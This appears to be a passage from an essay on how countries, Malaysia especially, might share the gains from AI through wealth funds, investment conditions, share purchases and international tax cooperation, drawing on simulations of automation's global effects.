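In late November 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia was considering an AI wealth fund for its citizens. He told two ministries to study possible methods, including Sanders's plan to give the American public half of each large AI company, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). He said he agreed in principle and that talks could begin before any legislation. The government hasn't said how it would finance the fund, who would receive payments or when payments would start.

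Financing is the hardest part. Sanders could take shares in whole companies because they are American. Malaysia could demand shares only in their local subsidiaries, whose reported profits the parent company can set almost at will. If a subsidiary sold $1 billion of AI services and paid its parent $950 million to use the model, a half share would entitle Malaysians to $25 million. Basing contributions on local sales would avoid this problem but would be close to a digital services tax.

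Malaysia may already have promised not to make American AI companies pay into a national fund. In October 2025 it agreed with the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, or to make American cloud providers pay into a domestic fund (White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025)). The commitment on cloud providers concerned an existing 6% contribution, but the United States could argue that it also covers an AI fund.

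It is unclear whether the promise binds Malaysia. In March 2026 its trade minister called the agreement "null and void" after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind it (Nation Thailand, *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling*, 2026). By July he was talking about consulting MPs before a decision on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

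Malaysia could instead make payments a condition of investing there. Anwar said Google had to put $146 million into water supply and train 1,000 young Malaysians in advanced AI in return for permission to invest $15 billion. The water money is about 1% of the investment, or roughly $4 per Malaysian, paid once. Malaysiakini's *避免AI发展扩大贫富差距，政府或设AI财富基金* reports that he conceded harsher terms might drive investors away, but compared them to the minimum wage, which multinationals opposed and then accepted. But those multinationals needed Malaysian workers, while a data centre needs land, water and electricity, which neighbouring countries can also offer.

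The most dependable method is to buy shares in foreign AI companies, chipmakers and power companies on the open market. No treaty prevents this, and Malaysia's state pension fund already invests heavily abroad. Like the insurance adjuster's shares, these holdings would gain value when workers lost most.

Buying enough AI shares to replace lost income would be expensive. If American clients automated a quarter of the Philippines' outsourced work, the country would lose about $10 billion a year. Replacing that from a fund that paid out 4% a year would take $250 billion, or half its GDP. If it bought the shares before they tripled in value, it would need about $83 billion, which is still far beyond its means without the kind of oil revenue that Norway used to build its fund.

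### When investors can leave

AI could also harm poorer countries by drawing investment away from them. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models this for 17 regions covering nearly all the world's people. It assumes that automation speeds up tenfold, raising capital's share of American income from about 34% to 60% by 2060.

In the model, interest rates affect whether a machine is cheaper than a worker. Suppose a $100,000 machine replaces one worker, and interest and wear cost 15% a year, or $15,000. A firm saves money by replacing an American worker paid $50,000 or a Chinese worker paid $18,000, but not an Indian worker paid $5,000. If demand for machines raises interest rates by five points, the yearly cost rises to $20,000 and the Chinese firm keeps its worker too. Investors also move their money to America, where it earns more.

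Benzell and Ye found that faster automation would raise American GDP in 2050 by 71% to 75% but barely change world GDP. China would not adopt the newest technology until 2046, and growth in India and Africa would slow. With still faster automation, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa would lose so much investment that they could not pay for their planned welfare programmes. Eventually growth would leave governments with more revenue than they needed.

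The simulation is now mainly of historical interest. China already installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined, so the simulation's long delay looks wrong. Each region also has only one business sector, so the model can't show American firms replacing Indian programmers with software. A newer IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, also expects the gap to widen. It finds that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones, but it considers much weaker AI.

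Rich countries face the same problem when they tax capital. Benzell and Ye simulated a basic income of $5,000 a year in the United States. Funding it with an income tax or a value-added tax lowered GDP by 2% to 3% by 2050 but greatly helped low-skilled people. Funding it with a higher corporate tax that other countries didn't match drove businesses abroad and left every group worse off.

Companies often move only their profits to low-tax countries. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Ireland owns few of the large technology companies but attracts their profits. Excluding a one-off payment from Apple, it collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, or over €5,000 per resident. Other small countries might copy Ireland, but they would be competing for the same profits.

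### What cooperation could fix

If governments agreed on tax rates and on where companies must report profits, companies would gain less by moving. Benzell and Ye note that this would make a basic income funded by corporate tax more attractive. But in the example at the start of this section, a shared rate of 15% would raise only 3.4 from the foreign owners of AI, about a quarter of what residents had lost, and a rate of 25% would raise 5.6. Cooperation also wouldn't stop clients abroad from automating the work they used to buy.

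Closing the rest of the gap would take payments between countries. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that if machines could do all work, the world would need a basic income run globally. A levy of 1% of world output would raise about $1.25 trillion a year, or roughly $150 for each person on Earth, which could be a quarter of average income in the poorest countries. The total would be about six times what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024, and they have been cutting aid since.

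The permit scheme for chips and robots could fund such a dividend, but each state would pay only its own citizens unless a treaty required it to share the money. The United States and China would have to agree to share, and the US withdrawal from the minimum tax shows how easily a large country can leave an international agreement. Poorer countries would have the most influence if they acted together, for example by charging AI companies the same price for access to their customers, minerals or electricity. A country that mainly exported office work would have little to withhold once AI could do that work.
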